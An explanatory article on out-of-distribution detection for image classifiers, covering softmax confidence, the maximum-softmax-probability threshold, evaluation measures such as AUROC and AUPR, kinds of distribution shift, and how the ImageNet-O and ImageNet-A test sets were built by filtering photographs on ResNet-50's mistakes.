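# Natural images that classifiers misidentify with high confidence: building test sets of unknown objects and reading their results

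## Classifiers, confidence and the detection of unknown objects

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list and gives that answer a probability, called its confidence. People photograph many more kinds of things than the list includes, so a classifier in everyday use will eventually process a picture of something that is not on it. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a test set of 2,000 photographs that includes one of the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network trained on 1,000 classes, labelled it "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. "Photosphere" is not among those classes, so no available label was right. The paper also shows a photograph of verdigris, the green crust that forms on old copper, which ResNet-50 labelled "jigsaw puzzle" with 99% confidence.

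A wrong label given with high confidence is worse than one given with low confidence, because nobody has a reason to check it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence even the difficult cases it should pass to a human. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to catch unfamiliar inputs automatically. An unknown image, or OOD image, shows no object from any of the classifier's training classes, while a known image, or in-distribution (ID) image, shows an object from one of them. Whether an image is unknown therefore depends entirely on which classes the classifier was trained on. For example, ResNet-50's training classes include triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, so the pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex in ImageNet-O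 count as unknown even though the two dinosaurs look rather similar.

### From photograph to probabilities

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers, using weights learned from a large set of labelled photographs. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers that describes the image in compressed form, and the last layer converts this list into one number per class, called a logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher logit means that the image is a better match for that class according to the learned weights.

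Logits are awkward to read, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a classifier with N classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the N probabilities add up to one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) divides every logit in the formula by a "temperature" T. T is 1 during training, which gives the version above.

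Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph logits of 5 for jellyfish, 2 for umbrella and 1 for jigsaw puzzle. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A modest change in a logit can change the confidence considerably. Raising the jellyfish logit from 5 to 7, for example, increases its probability to 99.1%.

The list has no entry for "none of these", so the probabilities of the listed classes must add up to one even when none of them fits. Softmax probabilities also don't depend on the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the example gives −5, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. A softmax probability therefore compares one class with the others on the list, without measuring whether any of them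 is a good match.

### The threshold rule and where it came from

The largest of the N probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. It is what people usually mean by a classifier's confidence, and it lies between 1/N and 1 (for 1,000 classes, between 0.1% and 100%). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using it as a detector. Compute the MSP of each image x, choose a threshold τ, and apply the rule

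$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } \max_i p_i(x) \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise reject it as unknown.}$$

An accepted image keeps the label that the classifier gave it. A rejected image can go to a person or be set aside as a candidate for a new class. The rule needs no retraining or extra computation, since the classifier already produces the probabilities. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) write the same rule in *ImageNet-OOD* with a general score s(x) in place of the MSP, and most later detectors use different choices of that score.

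Training rewards a network for putting nearly all the probability on the right class. A photograph of an unknown object should get low confidence because it ought to match no class especially well, so several logits should be close together and softmax should divide the probability among them. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) gives roughly this intuition, saying that known samples have one large probability, while OOD samples may have a much more uniform spread over the known classes.

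Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out that softmax rarely gives a uniform output, because the exponential exaggerates small differences between logits. When they fed random noise into a classifier for handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They found that unfamiliar inputs often got high confidence, but familiar inputs tended to get even higher confidence, so a threshold can help separate the two. The table gives some of their results. AUROC, defined in full below, is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one.

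| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on the unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | SUN | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (characters from typefaces) | 92% | 85% |
| Wall Street Journal text | Weblog text | 93% | 61% |

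The digit classifier gave typeface characters a mean confidence of 92%, yet the rule still ordered 85% of the pairs correctly. The last row gives reason for caution. Its classifier labelled words by part of speech, and Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that the weblog sentences are unusually close to the training text. They use "out-of-distribution" broadly here, since weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newspapers and this row tests a change of style rather than new classes. The other rows compare very different things, such as digits and static, so they don't show how well the rule works on unknown objects that look like known ones and are photographed in the same way.

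*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of reusing existing datasets as unknown data. It also calls the MSP a general-purpose baseline that is still not trivial to beat. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to challenge that baseline, using photographs of unknown objects to which ResNet-50 had already given high confidence. The photosphere's 99% confidence therefore reflects how the images were selected. It proves that such errors exist in ordinary photographs but doesn't show how common they are.

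### Natural and computed adversarial examples

The word "adversarial" in that paper's title can mislead, because most of the literature uses it for images deliberately altered to fool a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it almost imperceptibly. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

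A faster recipe came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The change η that they add to an image x with correct label y is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here J is the loss, which training tries to minimize, and θ is the network's weights. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The method uses only this sign and moves every pixel value by the same tiny step ε in the direction that increases the loss. On an ImageNet photograph, this changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a prominent network of the time, although the two versions look the same to a person. In another test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The definition of an adversarial example has changed little since. *Most Convolutional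 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as the result of a small, well-crafted perturbation of a natural input, and gives the example of a panda that a network no longer labels "panda".

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their natural adversarial examples as real-world, unmodified photographs. The examples are adversarial because a researcher selects them by running a classifier over many photographs and keeping some of those on which it fails.

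Unlike a computed example, an ImageNet-O photograph is unmodified. A failure on it cannot be dismissed as the result of an input that no camera would produce, and a defence against perturbations has nothing to remove. The altered panda is still a panda, so the correct label is on the list and the network missed it, whereas no label on the list fits the photosphere, and the best a classifier can do is return a low confidence. ImageNet-A, the companion set from the same paper, also contains unmodified photographs, but like the altered panda they show known objects, such as a fox squirrel that ResNet-50 labelled "sea lion".

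### ImageNet and the hierarchy behind its labels

Both sets take their names from ImageNet, and much of the difficulty in building test sets of unknown objects comes from how ImageNet is labelled. Its labels come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, one for each concept. A word with two meanings belongs to two synsets. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which names one class for the bird and another for the machine.

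WordNet also arranges concepts by generality. A broader concept is called a hypernym of a narrower one, which is its hyponym. One chain runs from cow up through placental, mammal and vertebrate to animal.

The full collection, ImageNet-21K, holds 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. Some papers, including *Natural Adversarial Examples*, also call it ImageNet-22K. Most classifiers train on a part of it called ImageNet-1K, which began as the dataset of a yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, plus 50 validation images per class held out for testing. The organisers picked the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. Some classes are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog, while others are broad.

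To fill each class, the organisers queried image search engines with the synset's names in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture contained the object. The labelled object is almost always present. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. But as *Flaws of ImageNet* notes, nobody offered the workers alternative labels, so a correctly labelled image may also contain objects from other classes.

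ImageNet-21K is a useful source of unknown images. It has more than 20,000 classes besides the 1,000 used for training, all collected by the same procedure, so its unknown images should differ from known ones in what they show but little in how they look. However, its labels overlap. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, explain that each image has a single label, which may come from any level of the hierarchy. They show two photographs of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". Deleting the 1,000 trained classes by name will therefore leave behind pictures of known objects under broader labels.

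### Measuring a detector

Suppose a tester has nine images, five known and four unknown, with these made-up confidences:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | known | unknown | known | unknown | known | known | unknown | known | unknown |

At a threshold of 0.90, the detector accepts three of the five known images and two of the four unknown ones. At 0.60, it accepts all five known images and three of the unknown ones. Accuracy depends on both the threshold and the proportion of known images. In a test where 99% of the images are known, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore report other measures, three of which appear in nearly every paper on the subject.

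**AUROC** is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. The nine images form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one known and one unknown image. The known image at 0.99 scores higher than all four unknown ones, the one at 0.95 higher than three, those at 0.90 and 0.80 higher than two each, and the one at 0.60 higher than only the unknown image at 0.40. The known image scores higher in 12 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 60%. A tied pair would count as half (Bitterwolf et al., 2023, *In or Out?*).

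AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted as the threshold is lowered. This example has four unknown images, so the curve moves right by 0.25 each time one is accepted, at heights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The area is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 0.60, the same figure as before. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%. A rule of thumb that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call debatable rates anything between 60% and 70% as "poor".

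**FPR@95** is the share of unknown images that the rule accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Lower values are better. With only five known images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold falls to 0.60 and three of the four unknown images pass, giving an FPR@95 of 75%. This measure is closest to practice because an operator can set the threshold from known images alone, before any unknown image arrives.

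FPR@95 can also be high when AUROC is high. Liang and colleagues tested the MSP on a network for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with cropped pictures from another dataset as the unknown images. AUROC was 95.3%, yet 34.7% of the unknown images passed at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. FPR@95 can also differ widely between two sets of unknown images with nearly the same AUROC. On their CIFAR-100 network, the MSP had an AUROC of 83.7% against cropped scene photographs and 83.2% against uniform random noise, but FPR@95 was 69.4% for the scenes and 88.3% for the noise. The measures can differ in this way because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR@95 uses a single threshold set by the least confident known images.

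**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, images are flagged as unknown one at a time, from the lowest confidence upward. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown images flagged so far. In the example, the first image flagged, at 0.40, is unknown, so precision is 1/1. The second unknown image is flagged third (2/3), the third is flagged sixth (3/6) and the fourth is flagged eighth (4/8). The average of these four precisions, a common way to compute the area, is 67%.

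This measure is useful when one group of images far outnumbers the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can be misleading in such cases. For example, if a test set has 10,000 known images and 10 unknown ones, a detector that flags all 10 unknown images and 5% of the known ones has an AUROC of at least 95%. But only 10 of its 510 flags are correct, so its precision at that threshold is about 2%.

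The price is that AUPR has no fixed chance level. A detector that scores images at random flags both groups in proportion to their numbers, so in a large test its precision stays near the share of positives whatever the threshold, and so does the area. For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known ones and used their validation images, 50 per class. That gives 10,000 known images against 2,000 unknown ones, and the chance level is

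$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 16.67\%$$

An AUPR of 20% on ImageNet-O is therefore a little better than guessing, although it would be far worse than guessing in a test with equal numbers of known and unknown images. A result below 16.67% is possible, and suggests that the detector tends to give unknown images more confidence than known ones. The chance level depends on the proportion of unknown images that the testers chose. It would drop to 3.8% if the same 2,000 photographs were tested against all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images.

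Papers also differ on which group they call positive. Liang and colleagues count known images as positive when they compute FPR, and so do Yang and colleagues for AUROC. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. A "false positive" is then an unknown image that the detector let through. The AUPR that Hendrycks and colleagues report for ImageNet-O treats the unknown images as positive, and under that convention a false positive is a known image that the detector threw out. Hendrycks and Gimpel give AUPR both ways, as do Liang and colleagues under the names AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. For the nine images the choice has these effects:

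| | Known images positive | Unknown images positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 60% | 60% |
| AUPR | 71% | 67% |
| Share of positives | 56% | 44% |
| False positive rate when at least 95% of positives are found | 75% | 80% |

Only AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative groups are swapped and the score is reversed, because the same pairs of images remain in the correct order. For ImageNet-O, the swap would change the chance level of AUPR from 16.67% to 83.33%, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing which group was positive and how many images each group had.

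## Deciding which kind of change to test: new objects or changed appearance

A picture can be unfamiliar to a classifier because it shows an object that is not on the class list, so that no available label is correct, or because it shows a listed object in an unusual way. Anyone building a test set has to choose between the two before collecting images.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its true label. The training data follow one joint distribution of images and labels, $P_{tr}(x, y)$, and the test data follow another, $P_{te}(x, y)$. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift by two conditions:

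$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

The test images look different from the training images, but the rule that connects an image to its label stays the same. Semantic shift concerns the sets of labels, $Y_{tr}$ and $Y_{te}$, that occur in the two collections:

$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$$

No class occurs in both, so every test label has probability zero in training.

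A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K has a class for ostriches, but its training images were mostly photographs. Testing it on a pencil sketch of an ostrich changes P(x) but not P(y|x), because the sketch still shows an ostrich. This is covariate shift, and a good system labels the sketch "ostrich". An ordinary photograph of a capacitor, an electronic component that is not among the 1,000 classes, matches the training photographs in lighting, framing and picture quality, but $P_{tr}(\text{capacitor}) = 0$. This is semantic shift, and a good system does not assign the object a class.

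P(x) also changes in the capacitor case, because the training set has no class of capacitor pictures, so a change in P(x) doesn't distinguish the two shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) avoids this problem by describing each image through its attributes. Semantic attributes determine the category, and covariate attributes can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the distribution of the semantic attributes, and a covariate shift changes the distribution of the others. The ostrich sketch is a covariate shift because it keeps the long neck and legs but loses the colours. The capacitor photograph is a semantic shift because it has the usual colours and lighting but none of the parts that mark a trained class. Which attributes count as semantic depends on the class list. Colour hardly matters for recognising an ostrich,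 but it is the main feature that identifies verdigris.

A classifier shown a single sketch should name the object, but an operator may still want to know that the images have changed. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. It needs a semantic shift detector to flag new objects such as bicycles, and they would add a covariate shift detector to flag night-time images, in which the categories are familiar but performance may fall. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for healthcare, finance and sensor systems, where a gradual change in the inputs can be a sign that predictions are becoming unreliable.

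### Other formulas for semantic shift

Many papers define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, $P_{tr}(Y) \neq P_{te}(Y)$. Gabetni and colleagues use this formula, as does *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), which adds that the change often introduces new categories or alters existing ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the shift in words, as a change in the labels over time, and gives an added class as an example. The formula is natural because a new class has probability zero in training and more than zero in the test, so it always changes $P(Y)$.

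P(Y) can also change without any new classes appearing. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of dogs and cats and then works at a shelter where 90% of the animals are dogs. P(Y) has moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), but every picture still shows a class the classifier was trained on, so it should reject none of them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this label shift and reserves the term semantic shift for novel classes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the P(Y) formula but requires that P(Y) change "to the extent that new classes appear".

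*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses a third formula, $P_{tr}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{te}(Y \mid X)$. Its example is a classifier for dogs and cats that meets a fox, which may look like a dog but needs a different label. The formula also covers cases where no new object appears but someone redefines a label, which changes the correct labels for existing images.

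The disjoint-label definition excludes both the shelter and the redefined label, which makes it the most useful of the three for building a test set. It describes everyday use poorly, because a working camera photographs both known and unknown objects, so its labels overlap with the training labels. In a test, the definition fits only the unknown images, which the tester then mixes with a separate set of known images. Wang and colleagues also give a P(Y|X) formula early in their paper, but their semantic test on ImageNet follows the disjoint-label definition in practice, because it uses ImageNet-21K classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K.

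### Where ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O belong

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A to test classification when the "input data distribution shifts", and ImageNet-O to test out-of-distribution detection when the "label distribution shifts". In the terms above, ImageNet-A tests covariate shift, since its images show trained classes, and the natural measure is accuracy. ImageNet-O tests semantic shift, and the natural measure is how well a score separates its images from images of known classes. "Label distribution" is the looser P(Y) wording, but ImageNet-O also meets the stricter definition because its classes are meant to be absent from training.

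To show how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues report the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two image collections using features extracted by a neural network. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. Some of that gap may come from the mix of classes rather than changed appearance, since ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-O, they instead aimed to change the objects while keeping everything else similar, so they drew on ImageNet-21K.

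### Near and far unknowns

Unknown images also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. Researchers call similar ones "near" and dissimilar ones "far". The Tyrannosaurus rex in ImageNet-O is a near unknown for a classifier trained on triceratops. Earlier tests of ImageNet classifiers used textures, scenes and synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a detector can identify some of these sets from local image statistics alone. It could then succeed without responding to the object.

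"Near" and "far" have no single definition. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), the rule depends on the dataset. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the near sets show specific objects such as bottles and apples, and the far sets show digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K has so many different classes that almost anything is close to one of them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group contains iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O.

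On ImageNet, near unknowns are harder to detect than far ones by construction, because they were put in the near group for being difficult. When the groups are based on content instead, near unknowns can be easier to detect. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the MSP had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets were harder, with an AUROC of 88.0% compared with 90.7% on the far sets.

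Humblot-Renaux and colleagues define near and far sets differently again. By their definition, near sets differ from the known images only in their classes, while far sets also have a large change of appearance. A high score on a far set may therefore come from the new objects or from the new appearance, and the score alone doesn't show which. A tester who wants to know about new objects should use sets that are near by this definition.

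### When is a class new?

Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and vehicle, and receives a photograph of a cat. By the disjoint-label definition the cat is unknown, because "cat" is not one of the classes. But Yang and colleagues point out that training only required the classifier to separate dogs from vehicles, not dogs from other animals. A rule that separates animals from vehicles would work equally well, and under that rule the cat is an unusual animal that can reasonably be grouped with the dogs. They call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift, and compare it to biased data collection in which one kind of animal has displaced the others.

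The answer depends on what else is in the training set. If the classifier also has a class for cats, "dog" can no longer stand for every animal. It could still stand for every dog-like animal, so the same question arises for the fox that Tamang and colleagues mention. ImageNet-1K leaves less room for such broad readings where its classes are narrow, as with its 120 dog breeds. The answer also depends on what the operator wants to do. Labeling a cat as a dog doesn't matter to someone separating animals from vehicles, but it gives someone counting dogs the wrong number.

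Training images don't determine what a label was supposed to mean, so Yang and colleagues avoided the question when they built ImageNet-OOD, a test set of untrained classes. Using the WordNet hierarchy, they replaced each trained class with the broadest category that still separated it from the other trained classes, and excluded everything in those categories from the test set. In the two-class example, this would widen "dog" at least to "animal" and exclude the cat. The test set therefore omits some of the unknown objects closest to the trained classes, which may be the ones an operator most wants to catch.

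ImageNet-1K has a class for violins but none for violas, so a viola is by definition an unknown object. But the visible difference between the two instruments is their size, which is hard to judge from a photograph of one alone, so they are nearly impossible to tell apart unless they are side by side.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition explains the difficulty. They call a distribution out-of-distribution if nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability, and they apply this to pairs of an image and its label. A viola photograph paired with the label "viola" has probability zero in training, whatever the photograph looks like, but a detector receives only the photograph. If pictures of violas and violins had exactly the same distribution, any score would rank a random violin above a random viola half the time, which is an AUROC of 50%, and this result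 would not indicate a flaw in the detector.

A related problem is that WordNet places scuba divers far from aqualungs (a breathing apparatus), but nearly every photograph in either ImageNet class shows a diver wearing one. Yang and colleagues removed class pairs with either problem.

### Detecting new classes or detecting failures

So far, an image has counted as known if its object belongs to a class on the class list. Yang and colleagues call detecting images outside those classes new-class detection. They contrast it with failure detection, where an image counts as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier labels a sketch of an ostrich "crane", the detector should accept the sketch under new-class detection, because ostrich is a known class, but flag it under failure detection, because the label is wrong.

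| Image | Classifier's label | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an ostrich | ostrich | accept | accept |
| Sketch of an ostrich | ostrich | accept | accept |
| Sketch of an ostrich | crane | accept | flag |
| Photograph of a capacitor | any | flag | flag |

New-class detection and failure detection should both flag the capacitor, because no label the classifier could give it would be right. But the images in ImageNet-A all show trained classes, so new-class detection should accept every one. DenseNet-121, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not use to select the images, gets only about 2% of them right, so failure detection should flag the other 98%.

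The argument for failure detection starts from the usual reason for wanting a detector, which is to stop a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. A wrong diagnosis misleads a doctor whether or not the correct disease was among the classifier's classes. Yang and colleagues credit Jaeger and colleagues (2023), among others, with the view that all methods for catching errors are scores with the same purpose, so researchers should test them all on one benchmark that takes the classifier's accuracy into account. They also note that much earlier work on new classes gave preventing failures as its motivation but measured something else.

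New-class detection makes more sense when the rejected images will be used for something. For example, a system that learns new categories over time might need to collect images of capacitors, a class it wasn't trained on. A failure detector would mix these with misclassified images of known classes, such as ostriches, and someone would have to separate them. New-class detection also makes classifiers easier to compare, because the unknown images are the same for every classifier with the same classes. Under failure detection, an image can be in-distribution for one network and out-of-distribution for another, so part of the difference between two networks' results comes from which images each one got wrong.

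The choice of goal can change a result considerably even when the images and the score stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested the MSP on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD with 13 networks, and its average AUROC was 79.8% for detecting new classes and 86.9% for detecting failures. The AUROC for failures is higher partly because misclassified known images tend to get low confidence, which lowers the AUROC for new classes but raises it for failures.

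### Counting changed appearance as known

A standard test of new-class detection uses images of known objects that look like the training set, so it can't show whether a detector also rejects known objects in an unfamiliar style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) adds such images to the known side. Its test has four groups: known objects that look like those in training, known objects with a changed appearance, near unknowns and far unknowns. The detector should accept the first two groups and reject the others.

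One of their tests imitates a hospital system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images come from a single collection in the Valencia region of Spain. The changed-appearance group has 132 X-rays from a second source and 243 from a medical school in Hannover, all showing the disease. The near unknowns are X-rays of bones and CT scans of COVID-19 patients, and the far ones include handwritten digits. A system that rejected every X-ray from another hospital would be of little use, but a test with images from only one hospital would not reveal this problem.

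Zhang and colleagues applied the same design to ImageNet-1K. They expanded the known images with 10,000 digitally corrupted pictures, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 trained classes, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. They left the unknown images unchanged, so any change in the result had to come from the added images. With ResNet-50, the AUROC of the MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% against near unknowns and from 85.2% to 72.3% against far ones. Most of the other detectors lost more than ten percentage points on the near sets. The size of the drop depends on how many changed images the testers add, because AUROC averages over all the known images.

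Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting detectors to accept these images. First, a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new. Second, a classifier that withholds its answer on blurred dogs loses whatever ability it had to recognise them. ResNet-50's results weaken the second reason, because it labelled only 54.4% of the enlarged known set correctly, compared with 76.2% of the ordinary images. Nearly half of the images that the detector was supposed to accept therefore had a wrong label, and withholding those answers would not have lost any correct ones. Supporters of failure detection would count many rejections of known images as successes. Full-spectrum evaluation is thus a stricter form of new-class detection, and a poor guide for anyone mainly concerned with wrong answers.

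### Finer divisions than two

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single best way to divide up distribution shifts, and several recent proposals add further distinctions. Gabetni and colleagues apply "near" and "far" to covariate shift as well, according to how much the input statistics have changed. They say the terms describe how difficult a shift is and are not a strict measurement.

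*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-grained from compositional semantic shift. In the paper's example, a classifier has been trained to recognize baskets. A bucket is a fine-grained unknown because it differs from a basket only in details such as the surface of its body. A cup is a compositional unknown because its parts look much like those of a basket but fit together differently. The method computes one score for changes in the parts and another for their arrangement, because a detector that examines each patch of an image separately can miss the cup.

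Another distinction applies to systems that use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text that can classify pictures from the class names alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe a "zero-shot shift", in which the known images themselves are unlike CLIP's training images. Satellite photographs, for example, may be ordinary for the task and for a classifier trained on them but still differ from the images used to train CLIP.

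Jaziri and colleagues make the finest distinctions, treating each type of corruption and each new dataset as a separate family, because an operator might clean up a noisy image, discard an irrelevant one and retrain on a new class. A single score is a poor basis for choosing among these responses. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data, existing scores separated altered CIFAR pictures, butterflies and digits from the known images, but the scores of these groups overlapped heavily with one another.

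They also prove that no test based on a single score can detect every change in the distribution of images. Many different images get the same score, so shifting probability among them changes the distribution of images but leaves the distribution of scores exactly the same. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that sketches and capacitors are an example. Jaziri and colleagues' own method replaces the single score with several measurements, taken while a diffusion model (a generative model that removes noise from an image in steps) reconstructs the picture.

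## Selecting images by one classifier's mistakes: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Most ordinary photographs are easy for a good classifier, so a random sample makes a weak test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore kept only photographs on which a fixed classifier, ResNet-50, had failed. Other researchers were already using this method, called adversarial filtration, to build text datasets. Basart, a co-author, notes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that the text datasets leave out only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O keep only the hardest.

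### Building ImageNet-O

The procedure for unknown objects has four steps:

1. Download ImageNet-21K.
2. Delete every image that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K.
3. Run ResNet-50 on the remaining images and keep those that it assigns to one of its own classes with high confidence.
4. Go through what is left and select high-quality pictures by hand.

The result was a set of 2,000 photographs.

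The paper gives no number for "high confidence", and neither does *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, or Basart's account of the same procedure. The best-known examples have confidences of 99%, but they may be the most striking ones. A reader of these three documents can't tell whether the lowest confidence in the set was 95% or 60%, and can't repeat the selection exactly.

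Hendrycks and colleagues drew on ImageNet-21K to keep appearance consistent, so that if a detector scores verdigris and a jigsaw puzzle differently, the object is the likely reason. This argument is stronger for the pool than for the finished set, because the confidence filter keeps only a small and unusual part of the pool. That part could differ from typical ImageNet photographs in more than the objects shown, for instance by containing more close-ups or stronger textures.

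Graduate students selected the images for both datasets by hand over several months. Basart explains that many ImageNet test images show objects from several classes, which makes the usual crowdsourced labelling unreliable for this purpose. The students therefore memorised the class list and accepted a picture as high-quality only if it showed a single, recognisable object. This check is especially important for ImageNet-O. A known object that gets through step 2 under a broader label will easily pass step 3, because ResNet-50 classifies it correctly with high confidence. Later checks did find known objects in the finished set.

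Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the 200 trained classes that count as known in the test. These cover most of the broad categories in ImageNet-1K and include jellyfish, jigsaw puzzle and triceratops. Basart notes that detectors that need examples of unfamiliar images during training can use the other 800 classes. ImageNet-21K should not be used for training because it contains the classes that the test treats as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on it.

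### Building ImageNet-A

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 classes, many of them also on the ImageNet-O list, so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. They thought calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier reveals little about a classifier's faults compared with calling a Persian cat a candle. They avoided rare classes such as snow leopard and broad ones such as spiral, and they left out "iPod" because iPods had changed so much since 2012. They also avoided classes that often form the backdrop, such as valley, and groups that overlap, such as pencil case and pencil sharpener.

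The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. ImageNet's own test set was too small a source, because the first round of filtering would have removed every image in some classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50. They trained one further on only the 200 classes. The other kept its original training on all 1,000 classes, but they used only its logits for those 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, which in the usual scheme are the four corners, the centre and a mirror image of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

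Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. To keep the errors varied, a second round of filtering allowed each confusion to appear at most 15 times. The students then selected 7,500 photographs from the resulting shortlist. The dragonfly class shows how many images this process uses up:

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
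| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – |
| Basic filter with ResNet-50 | 8,925 | 11% |
| Automatic shortlist | 1,452 | 16% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 6% |

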